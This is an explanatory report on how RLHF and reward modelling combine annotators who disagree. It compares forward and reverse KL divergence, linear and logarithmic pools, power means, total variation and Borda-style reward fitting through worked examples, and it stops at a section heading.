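# Forward and reverse divergences as rules for combining annotators who disagree

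## How a model is trained on people who disagree

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to answer questions partly from human judgments. Companies pay annotators to write good answers to sample prompts and to pick the better of two model responses. Annotators often disagree, sometimes about politics or religion and sometimes just about how blunt or long an answer should be. Training still produces a single model, so the training procedure has to settle these disagreements, and it works like a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one.

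Much of the rule for combining annotators who disagree comes from the divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The most common one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, gives different numbers depending on which distribution comes first, and researchers call the two orders forward and reverse. How each order treats a minority of annotators is a question for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

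### The training pipeline

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This distribution is called its policy, π, and a user who asks the same question many times receives samples from it. A base model, which has not yet been trained on human feedback, has learned only to continue text from the internet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a large base model that was given a sentence about the US president in 2006 to complete. It named George W. Bush and then continued with senators, treaties and calendar trivia. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which took its familiar three-step form with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

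The first step is supervised training on answers people wrote, about 10,000 of them for InstructGPT. This training raises the probability the model gives to those answers.

In the second step annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a function r that gives each response one score. In practice it is usually the language model from the first step with a small extra layer that outputs a number. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts here. The scores connect to the choices through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

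P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if A's score is one point higher, it predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The third step optimises the policy against the reward model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the high scorers. Because the scores only approximate what people want, unrestrained optimisation goes wrong in recognisable ways: Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible-looking mathematics with absurd answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after the first step. The quantity to maximise is

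average reward under π − β · KL(π || π_ref).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With a smaller β, training optimises the reward harder.

Training recipes have expanded since 2022. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the same penalised objective. Leading models now also train at length on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and annotators' tastes matter little. Annotators' disagreement matters in the rest of the training, which covers tone, caution, contested questions and anything else a program can't check.

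### Why one model means aggregation

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A to response B for the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a single score. If nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit predicts a 70% win rate for A, which requires A's score to exceed B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap describes the group and may not match any one annotator's view. The seven might find A far better, and the three might find it offensive.

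The Bradley–Terry model can be read as describing a single judge who chooses inconsistently, so that a 7–3 split reflects one shared opinion plus noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies a matching assumption built into the pipeline, that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. But ten people who waver over one opinion can produce the same ten labels as ten people split between two firm opinions, and because the standard loss ignores who gave which label, the resulting reward model is identical. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that reward modelling under real disagreement aggregates preferences as well as estimating them. It settles trade-offs between people without making the method explicit. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*,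 likewise treat loss functions across machine learning as implicit aggregation rules.

Disagreement is sometimes noise. If the question is whether a response contains a factual error, a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how to treat dissent depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, dissent is error. If they supply evidence, it depends on what the evidence concerns. A split over a fact suggests that somebody is mistaken, but a split over community standards is itself what needs measuring. If they have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, how to treat dissent is a question of fairness. Developers seldom say which role they have in mind.

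When several annotators judge the same pair, developers can record the percentage who preferred each option or only the majority's verdict. In the example, a majority label treats the 7–3 split as 10–0. The fit then keeps improving as A's lead grows, so training pushes the two scores apart until something else stops it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority label. The training data for those systems no longer includes the minority's judgments, so no choice of divergence can recover them.

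### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions p and q over the same responses y, the KL divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The divergence between two distributions is a weighted sum over responses. Each term is the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first distribution's probability. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

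Suppose 70% of annotators would answer yes to some question and 30% no, so that p = (0.7, 0.3), while a model answers yes 90% of the time, so that q = (0.9, 0.1). With natural logarithms,

KL(p || q) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 ≈ 0.154

KL(q || p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 ≈ 0.116

The model gives the minority answer a third of its proper share. The first sum weights that shortfall by the annotators' 0.3, the second by the model's own 0.1. The gap between the two orders widens as the model drifts further toward yes:

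| Model's probabilities (yes, no) | KL, annotators first | KL, model first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| 1, 0 | infinite | 0.357 |

Dropping the 30% altogether gives an infinite divergence in one order and 0.357 in the other. But both columns reach zero at the same policy, shown in the top row, so a model that is free to match a single target will keep the 30% under either order. The order affects the outcome only when something rules out an exact match. The model may be too simple for the target, the objective may contain a second term, such as a reward, or there may be several annotators with different distributions, which one policy cannot match all at once.

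KL is one member of a larger family, the f-divergences. Each has the form

D_f(π || p) = Σ p(y) f( π(y) / p(y) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = −log t gives KL(p || π), and f(t) = t log t gives KL(π || p). Other choices of f give other standard measures, for example (t − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) works with a subfamily in which one parameter, α, moves smoothly from the first KL order (as α approaches 0) to the second (as α approaches 1), so intermediate settings exist too.

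### Which direction is forward

Training adjusts the policy π and holds a target distribution fixed. The target may be the annotators' distribution or the reference model. Forward KL is KL(target || π), and reverse KL is KL(π || target). Lambert and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) both use the terms this way. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two are also called inclusive and exclusive, or mass-covering and mode-seeking. The last two names describe tendencies, and whether they appear depends on the setting.

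Not everyone follows this convention, so a reader who meets either word in a paper should check the formula. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) look for a single distribution that best represents a group of agents. They write the distribution they are solving for first and call that order forward. This report calls it reverse KL, and calls their reverse order forward KL. Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for both orders in the same article, first for the divergence of a policy from a default policy and then for the divergence of an expert's answers from the policy.

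The symbol β also needs care, because Halpern and colleagues use it for the inverse of the penalty strength. In their survey, a large β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation.

### Three descriptions of an annotator

To ask how a rule treats annotators, one has to say what an annotator is, mathematically. The literature has three answers.

An annotator can be represented as a probability distribution over responses, which gives how often this person would give each answer. Lee and colleagues describe agents this way. An annotator can also be represented as a ranking, the usual ballot in voting theory, which places A above B and B above C but doesn't show by how much. A third option is a private reward function, which assigns a number to each response so that the gaps between numbers show the strength of the preference.

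A ranking carries less information than rewards or a probability distribution. Suppose one annotator gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 5, 1 and 0. Their rankings are the same. The softmax, a common way to turn rewards into a distribution, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. It gives the first annotator roughly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and the second (0.98, 0.02, 0.01). Taking logarithms of these probabilities recovers the rewards, up to an added constant. The rewards can't be recovered from a ranking, since any numbers in the right order would fit it.

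The softmax link is an assumption, since someone who mildly prefers A might still write A every time. A rule that adds up rewards across people also needs one person's 5 to be comparable with another's, and it is unclear what would make them comparable. A single comparison records only which response won. Strength of preference could show in how consistently a person chooses A over B (73% of the time for the first annotator above and 98% for the second, if the Bradley–Terry model holds for each), but measuring that would mean asking the same person about the same pair many times.

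### Three places where a divergence acts

The pipeline contains a divergence at three points.

The first stage of training fits the model π to the annotators' written answers. The loss is the average of −log π(y) over those answers, and it differs from KL(target || π) only by the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. Supervised training therefore minimizes forward KL, and with many annotators the target is the mixture of all their answers.

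At the second point, developers fit the reward model to comparisons. For each pair of responses, the annotators split, for example 0.7 to 0.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a split from the responses' scores. Maximising the probability of the recorded choices again minimises the forward KL from the annotators' split to the predicted one, averaged over pairs. This time, however, the result is a set of scores. With enough data and freely adjustable scores, they rank responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative (the Borda score).

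The third point is the penalty, which is normally the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model.

| Place | Target | What training adjusts | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting written answers | the annotators' answers | the policy | forward |
| Fitting the reward model | the annotators' split on each pair | the scores | forward |
| Penalising departure | the reference model | the policy | reverse |

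The usual directions are conventions, and researchers have tried others. Zeng and colleagues describe methods that fit a model to written answers by reverse KL, which requires generating fresh responses from the model during training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both directions as the penalty in a mathematics-training experiment and finds that reverse KL works better. It suggests that forward KL probably kept the model's output more varied than mathematics requires. This result concerns problems with checkable answers and has little bearing on contested questions, where variety may be the goal.

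Lambert shows that maximising the whole penalised objective, reward included, is the same as minimising another reverse KL, from the policy to a new target, which is the reference model reweighted toward high-scoring responses. This result is the basis for the common statement that reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. Annotators shape the target through their comparisons, which set the scores, and through their written answers, which shaped the reference model in the first step. Even if the reference model reproduces the proportions of those written answers, the reweighting changes those proportions wherever the scores differ, and changes them more when β is small.

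The rule for combining annotators therefore depends on both the direction of the divergence and the distribution it is measured against. Forward KL to the annotators' answers includes the 30% minority in its target. Forward KL to the reference model instead targets the answers that model produced before preference training, so if the minority's answer was rare among them, the penalty does little to protect it.

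## Averaging annotators' answers: arithmetic and geometric means

In the simplest case, developers collect written answers to a prompt and fit the policy π to them, without the reward model or the penalty. Suppose the annotators fall into groups. Group i makes up a share w_i of the annotators, the shares sum to one, and p_i(y) is how often its members would give response y. No single policy can match every p_i when the groups differ, so the fitted policy is some kind of average of the p_i, and the order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines which kind.

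Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. They wanted to combine several experts' forecasts into one, and they call the task opinion pooling. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, survey the rules in use. The two best known are the linear pool, which is the weighted arithmetic mean,

m(y) = Σ_i w_i p_i(y),

and the logarithmic pool, which is the weighted geometric mean divided by a constant Z so that it sums to one,

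g(y) = (1/Z) Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i), where Z = Σ_y Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i).

### Two directions, two averages

Take forward KL first, averaged over the groups. Splitting the logarithm gives

Σ_i w_i KL(p_i || π) = Σ_i w_i Σ_y p_i(y) log p_i(y) − Σ_i w_i Σ_y p_i(y) log π(y).

The first term doesn't contain π, so training can't change it. In the second term log π(y) is the same for every group, so one can add up the groups first, which leaves −Σ_y m(y) log π(y). The groups now enter only through their arithmetic mean. Adding and subtracting Σ_y m(y) log m(y) turns the whole expression into

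Σ_i w_i KL(p_i || π) = KL(m || π) + Σ_i w_i KL(p_i || m).

The last term measures how far apart the groups are and does not depend on π. The term before it is zero when π = m and positive otherwise, so the linear pool m minimizes the averaged forward KL.

For reverse KL the same split gives

Σ_i w_i KL(π || p_i) = Σ_y π(y) log π(y) − Σ_y π(y) Σ_i w_i log p_i(y).

The inner sum over groups is the logarithm of Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i), which equals log g(y) + log Z. Substituting this in,

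Σ_i w_i KL(π || p_i) = KL(π || g) − log Z.

Again only one term depends on π, and it is zero at π = g, so the logarithmic pool minimizes averaged reverse KL. Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy (2026) derive both results with Lagrange multipliers in *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging*, for robots that merge their maps of where a target might be.

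The arithmetic mean averages probabilities, and the geometric mean averages their logarithms. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001 are close on the ordinary scale but far apart on the log scale, because one is 200 times the other. The two pools therefore differ mostly in how they treat responses that some group would almost never give.

### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that a prompt asks whether a disputed law is good. Response A says yes, B says no, and C sets out the case on each side. Seventy per cent of annotators would give A, B and C in the proportions (0.80, 0.02, 0.18), and the other thirty per cent in the proportions (0.02, 0.80, 0.18).

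| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% group | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 30% group | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Linear pool | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric means are 0.265, 0.060 and 0.180, which sum to 0.505. Dividing each by that sum gives the bottom row.

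Moving from the linear to the logarithmic pool, the minority's favourite loses more than half its probability. The majority's favourite also loses a little, and the compromise answer, C, gains what they lose. C doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, even though each group would answer C exactly 18% of the time, because one group almost never answers A and the other almost never answers B. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) has a more extreme example. One expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it 49.98%.

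Whether that is a fault depends on which properties the average should have. With three or more responses, the linear pool is the only rule that calculates the probability of any set of responses solely from the probabilities the groups give that set, using the same formula for every set. The logarithmic pool doesn't do this, as C shows, but it has a property that Koliander and colleagues call external Bayesianity. If each response's probability is multiplied by a factor that is the same for every group, the result is the same whether the multiplication comes before or after pooling. Reward optimisation multiplies the reference model's probabilities by factors of this kind, so the order of pooling and optimising wouldn't matter under the logarithmic pool but generally would under the linear pool.

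### Why the log loss is not special

It may seem that the arithmetic mean comes from the logarithm in the supervised loss and that a different loss would treat the minority differently.

A scoring rule S(π, y) gives the policy π a score when an annotator answers y. The rule is strictly proper if, for every distribution q of answers, only π = q maximizes the expected score. The logarithmic score log π(y), the Brier score 2π(y) − Σ_z π(z)², and the spherical score π(y)/‖π‖₂ are all strictly proper.

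Now let the answers come from a mixed crowd. A sampled answer comes from group i with probability w_i, and then equals y with probability p_i(y). The average score is

Σ_i w_i Σ_y p_i(y) S(π, y) = Σ_y m(y) S(π, y).

The right-hand side is the expected score when answers come from m, and for a strictly proper rule, its only maximum is at π = m. Every strictly proper rule applied to sampled answers therefore gives the linear pool. The averaging happens when the answers are collected into the dataset, before the loss is computed. For the Brier score, the expected score is Σ m(y)² − Σ (m(y) − π(y))², which is highest only when π = m.

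The scoring rule's propriety matters. If developers rewarded the policy with the probability π(y) it gave to each sampled answer, the average reward would be Σ m(y) π(y), and the best policy would put all its probability on the most common answer. In the example, A's probability would rise from 57% to 100%.

The logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability of the answer actually given. This makes it practical, since nobody has to sum over every possible text. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) avoided that sum for the Brier and spherical scores by applying them to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They trained translation and summarisation models this way and fine-tuned two LLaMA language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Changing only the loss often improved the output,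 but it would not have changed the pooling rule, because a model that matches the data at every token also matches the distribution of whole answers. The groups' weights do shift within an answer, though. After an opening that only the minority would write, the correct next-token distribution is almost entirely the minority's.

This appears to conflict with the forecasting literature, where Neyman and Roughgarden report that each proper loss has its own pooling rule, with the logarithmic pool for the log loss and the linear pool for the Brier score. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, traces the difference to the order of the arguments. In supervised training, the policy is scored on answers from the groups. The forecasters' rule reverses these roles and scores each group's distribution as a forecast of answers from π. With the log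 score, the reversed version is averaged reverse KL. With the Brier score, the divergence is a squared distance, which is the same in both orders, so both give the linear pool. Krüger extends this to a wide class of scores called kernel scores. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, found the same pattern in combining people's degrees of belief. Squared distance and one order of KL give arithmetic averaging, while the other order of KL gives geometric averaging.

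The forecasters make the swap because each loss's own pool gives the largest guaranteed improvement over trusting an expert at random, whichever outcome occurs. In the 70/30 example, the logarithmic pool gives every response a log probability 0.68 above the weighted average of the groups' log probabilities. The linear pool beats that average by 0.76 on A and 1.43 on B, but only equals it on C. Such a guarantee is clearly useful for forecasts, where one outcome will occur and settle who was right. For annotators, it is useful only if log p_i(y) measures how much group i wants response y. Lee and colleagues assume that it does. They prove that a logarithmic pool can then leave every member better off than acting alone, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes. A linear pool never can. The logarithmic pool does not always achieve this, and in the 70/30 example both groups do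 worse under either pool than they would alone.

### Averaging the divergences, or diverging from the average

Deriving the logarithmic pool requires a separate divergence for each group, but developers usually put everyone's answers into one dataset, whose distribution is m. With m as the only target, an unrestricted policy matches it under either order of KL.

| What training minimises | Where an unrestricted policy ends up |
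|---|---|
| Σ w_i KL(p_i \|\| π) | linear pool |
| KL(m \|\| π) | linear pool |
| KL(π \|\| m) | linear pool |
| Σ w_i KL(π \|\| p_i) | logarithmic pool |

So switching from forward to reverse KL on a pooled dataset doesn't change how the groups combine. People who warn about the choice of direction usually overlook this. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which concerns image generators, describes forward KL as mean-seeking and says that reverse KL "concentrates on the dominant mode". Its target is also a single policy, so the two directions should differ in this way only if the model can't reproduce that policy, which a later section covers. Consistent with this, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) trains a model by reverse KL towards one target model and proves that the forward KL error also shrinks, at a rate of one over the number of preference examples.

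To get the logarithmic pool, developers would have to know who wrote each answer and estimate each group's distribution separately. They could also train one model per group and average the models' logits (the scores that the last layer turns into probabilities), which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling. Institutions that can't share their data do something similar. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies models that each optimise their own reward, with a reverse KL penalty for moving away from a reference. In some versions, the reference is a weighted geometric mean of the policies a model observes. The distributions here express preferences rather than beliefs that could be right or wrong.

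Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool also depends on how developers group annotators. Suppose the 70% group's proportions arise because 80% of its members always write A, 2% always write B and 18% always write C, and the minority's proportions arise in the same way. Pooling the individuals linearly gives the same (0.57, 0.25, 0.18) as pooling the two groups. Pooling them logarithmically gives no distribution, because at least one person assigns zero to each response, which makes the product zero everywhere. A developer who uses the logarithmic pool therefore chooses part of the rule when deciding whether to group annotators by age, country or political party.

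### Whether reverse KL favours the majority

People often say that reverse KL sides with the majority. For averaged reverse KL and two responses, one can test the claim with a formula. Dividing g(A) by g(B) cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

log( g(A) / g(B) ) = Σ_i w_i log( p_i(A) / p_i(B) ).

Each group contributes its size multiplied by its log-odds, which measure how sure it is. If a 70% group favours A, a 30% group favours B, and they are equally sure, the majority always comes out ahead:

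| Each group's certainty | A under the linear pool | A under the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 99.99% | 0.70 | 0.98 |

As the groups become more certain of their answers, the linear pool approaches their actual shares, while the logarithmic pool approaches 100/0. At 99% certainty the logarithmic pool already gives about 86/14, and the claim looks right for groups this sure. At 60% certainty the two pools give nearly the same result.

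That result depends on the two groups being equally certain, though. Suppose the 70% favour A only mildly, at 60/40, and the 30% are 99.9% sure of B. In log-odds, the majority contributes 0.7 × 0.41 = 0.28 towards A and the minority contributes 0.3 × 6.91 = 2.07 towards B, so the logarithmic pool gives A about 14%. The linear pool also puts B ahead, because annotators in the majority would themselves write B 40% of the time, but it gives A 42%. However sure the minority becomes, the linear pool can't take A below 42%. The logarithmic pool can take A arbitrarily close to zero. If the minority gives A a one-in-a-million chance, for example, the logarithmic pool gives it about 2%.

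Vojnović works through a similar reversal. One of three models has a quarter of the total influence and prefers one response by a reward of 6. The other two share the remaining three quarters and prefer a different response by a reward of 1. When each model repeatedly optimises a fixed reward while staying near the geometric mean of the models it observes, all three converge on the first model's favourite, because 0.25 × 6 exceeds 0.75 × 1. A single logarithmic pool of the softmax probabilities from these rewards also favours that response, giving it 55%, while a linear pool gives the two favourites 39% and 38%.

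A confident outlier can also move the pooled answer to a point that no annotator prefers. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Vo and Valera, 2026) gives an example with three bell curves in a plane, two of them broad and close together near the origin and the third narrow and about four units away. Logarithmic pooling averages the curves' centres, weighting each by its curve's precision, which is higher for narrower curves. With equal pooling weights, the pooled centre is 2.5 units along the line towards the outlier, because the outlier has 58% of the total precision. If the line were a scale from gentle to blunt, two annotators with weak preferences for gentle answers and one with a strong preference for blunt ones would produce a model blunter than the first two wanted and gentler than the third did.

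There is a good argument for giving confident forecasts more weight. Neyman and Roughgarden pool a forecaster who is 99.9% sure with one who is at 50%, and get about 97%, against 75% from the linear pool. If the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that things they call 99.9% likely happen 99.9% of the time, then the first must have strong evidence and the second has none. This argument doesn't carry over easily to annotators with conflicting values. An annotator who would always write B is consistent, but it is unclear what that consistency is evidence of.

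### Vetoes and near-vetoes

In the logarithmic pool, any group with positive weight can veto a response y by giving it zero probability, because p_i(y) = 0 makes the product zero whatever the other groups prefer. One per cent of annotators could remove a response that the other 99% would always give. Statisticians therefore usually define the logarithmic pool only where nobody assigns zero. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical OR and the logarithmic pool to a logical AND, because a response survives the first if any group supports it and the second only if every group does.

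Vetoes don't favour the majority either. If each group in the three-response example lowers its probability for the other's favourite from 0.02 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to its own favourite, the logarithmic pool goes from (0.52, 0.12, 0.36) to about (0.23, 0.01, 0.76). If the groups go down to zero, they veto each other's favourites and C gets all the probability, so the model only ever gives a response that each group would give less than a fifth of the time. In both cases, the linear pool stays within a percentage point of where it was.

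Language models end in a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, so a model trained on one group can't completely veto an answer. It can come close, but how close is hard to measure. If twenty sampled answers are all B, the group might choose A once in a hundred times or once in a million. Developers would therefore need to set a minimum probability for responses they haven't observed. If two groups weighted 70/30 are each certain of opposite answers, a minimum of 1% gives the majority's answer 86%, and a minimum of one in 100,000 gives it 99%. Abdelnaby and colleagues had a similar problem with their robots. Standard numerical solvers impose a minimum of about one in 100,000 on every location, which uses up a tenth of the probability on a map of 10,000 cells, and a prompt has far more possible answers than that map has cells.

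### Total variation: majority rule without a direction

If the goal were a divergence that hands everything to the majority, total variation distance would be a better candidate than reverse KL. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions,

TV(p, π) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − π(y)|,

and because it is symmetric it has no forward and reverse.

In the 70/30 example, the weighted average of TV(p_i, π) is smallest when π is the majority's own distribution, p_1 = (0.80, 0.02, 0.18). To prove this, we can split the majority's weight of 0.7 into 0.3 and 0.4. By the triangle inequality, the distances from π to the two groups' distributions, each weighted by 0.3, add up to at least 0.3 times the distance between those distributions. This sum reaches its lower bound at π = p_1, and the remaining term, 0.4 × TV(p_1, π), is zero only there. Moving π from p_1 towards the minority's distribution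 increases the majority's weighted distance by more than it reduces the minority's.

In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study the same rule for citizens who divide a public budget. If 100 voters want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another, the rule gives the first project everything, whereas the mean splits the money almost evenly. With more than two camps, the largest can win without a majority. If 40% of annotators always give one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, minimising average total variation puts all the probability on the first answer.

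Squared distance is also symmetric but gives the linear pool, so symmetry isn't the cause. The difference is the one between a median and a mean. A single extreme report pulls a mean further than a median, and Freeman and colleagues object to averaging budgets for this reason, since a voter who wants a 60/40 split can report 100/0 to drag the result closer to it. If voters judge a division by its total absolute difference from their own ideal, minimising the average difference gives them no reason to lie. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof by Brandt and others that no rule is at once truthful, proportional when every voter backs a single project, and efficient, meaning that no voter could be made better off without making another worse off.

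### From near-veto to near-union

The two pools belong to a continuous family. Koliander and colleagues prove that averaging an α-divergence over the groups, with π in the second position, gives a power mean,

π(y) ∝ ( Σ_i w_i p_i(y)^r )^(1/r), with r = α.

The proof runs like the two above: the averaged divergence equals a positive constant times a single α-divergence from this mean to π, plus another constant. Their numbering puts forward KL at 1 and reverse KL at 0, the opposite of the one in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, so the exponent r is the safer guide. In the 70/30 example the family gives:

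| Exponent r | Divergence averaged over groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | limit: lowest probability from any group | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| −1 | chi-squared, Σ (π − p_i)² / p_i | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0 | reverse KL (logarithmic pool) | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ½ | squared Hellinger distance | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 1 | forward KL (linear pool) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | chi-squared, Σ (p_i − π)² / π | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
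| towards +∞ | limit: highest probability from any group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

At the top, a response's probability is limited by the group that favours it least, and the compromise dominates. At the bottom, a response can be likely if just one group strongly favours it. Group sizes have no effect at either end, so A and B tie. The majority's favourite, A, has its largest lead over the minority's favourite, B, at the logarithmic pool, where A is more than four times as likely. This partly supports calling reverse KL majoritarian, though the result depends on the two groups being equally sure.

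When the power mean's exponent r is zero or negative, an answer gets zero probability if any group gives it zero. A positive r avoids this, but a group's influence can still be larger or smaller than its share of the population. If each group would always give its own favourite answer, the power mean makes each favourite's probability proportional to w_i^(1/r). For a population split 70/30, the combined probabilities match the split only at r = 1, the linear pool. They are about 84/16 at r = ½ and about 60/40 at r = 2.

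Razafindralambo and colleagues give a separate argument for keeping the exponent r between 0 and 1. They show that only in this range is the pool's log probability for an observed outcome always at least the average of its members' log probabilities. The 70/30 example violates this condition on both sides of the range. At r = 2 the pool gives C 0.14, less than the 0.18 that both groups give it, and at r = −1 it gives A 0.23, below the groups' geometric mean of 0.26. In their tests combining several image or text classifiers, the best exponent was also in or near this range. Vo and Valera favour the midpoint, the Hellinger case, for combining different kinds of data about the same object. In their three-curve illustration, the Hellinger pool puts more weight around the two members that agree than the logarithmic pool does, and spreads out less than the linear pool.

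## What a reward model counts when annotators conflict

A reward model r is trained on comparisons that show how often annotators prefer one response to another. Because these comparisons don't show how often anyone would write a given response, neither the linear nor the logarithmic pool applies directly.

Write P(x, y) for the share of annotators who prefer response x to response y, and q for the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, σ(r(x) − r(y)). For one pair, the usual loss is

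The cross-entropy −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q) equals KL( (P, 1 − P) || (q, 1 − q) ) plus the entropy of (P, 1 − P).

As in supervised training, fitting the reward model minimises forward KL because training cannot change the entropy of the annotators' choices. With two responses, the divergence can reach zero. Three responses have three pairwise win rates but only two independent score gaps, so the model usually cannot match all three rates exactly.

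### Matching average win rates

Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair from a distribution D, and suppose every response can have any score. The derivative of a pair's loss with respect to r(x) is the predicted win rate minus the observed one, σ(r(x) − r(z)) − P(x, z). At the minimum these differences cancel out across x's opponents z:

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) P(x, z).

The right-hand side is x's Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers x to a randomly drawn alternative (a response drawn against itself counts as half a win). The fitted model therefore matches each response's average win rate, even if its predictions for every pair are wrong.

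The ranking follows from this condition. Let F(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)), which is the average win rate the model predicts for a response with score t. F is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since x's Borda score equals F(r(x)), a response with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Several later authors rediscovered it, all assuming that the comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, an assumption the proof doesn't need. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the theorem to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator was. They also checked it in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone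 valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, the value was twice the number half the time and zero the other half, so the average value still equalled the number. The Borda score dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold, and the fitted scores followed it.

The theorem assumes that there are enough comparisons to know every win rate, that each response's score can be set independently, and that the best fit has finite scores. A response that wins every comparison breaks the last assumption, because raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a small penalty on large scores restores a finite solution and keeps the Borda order when developers sample all responses equally. The other two assumptions are harder to meet, because annotators compare only a few responses per prompt and real reward models calculate all their scores from shared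 parameters.

### A majority preference that loses

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 0.7. C's average is 0.2. If each pair is sampled equally often, the reward model ranks B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

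Solving the matching condition gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks A and B in the wrong order, but lowering B's score to correct this would make B's unanimous win over C less likely under the model. Reverse KL would be infinite for any finite scores, because every annotator prefers B to C and the model would still give C some chance of winning.

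The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed in the 18th century that voters give each candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. For every hundred annotators, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring wide acceptability over strong support, and they report the standard complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Whether that is a defect depends on the prompt. The rule would produce dull poems, but a model that answers millions of people about a disputed law might do well to avoid the response that 40% of them like least.

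The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

### Which responses compete

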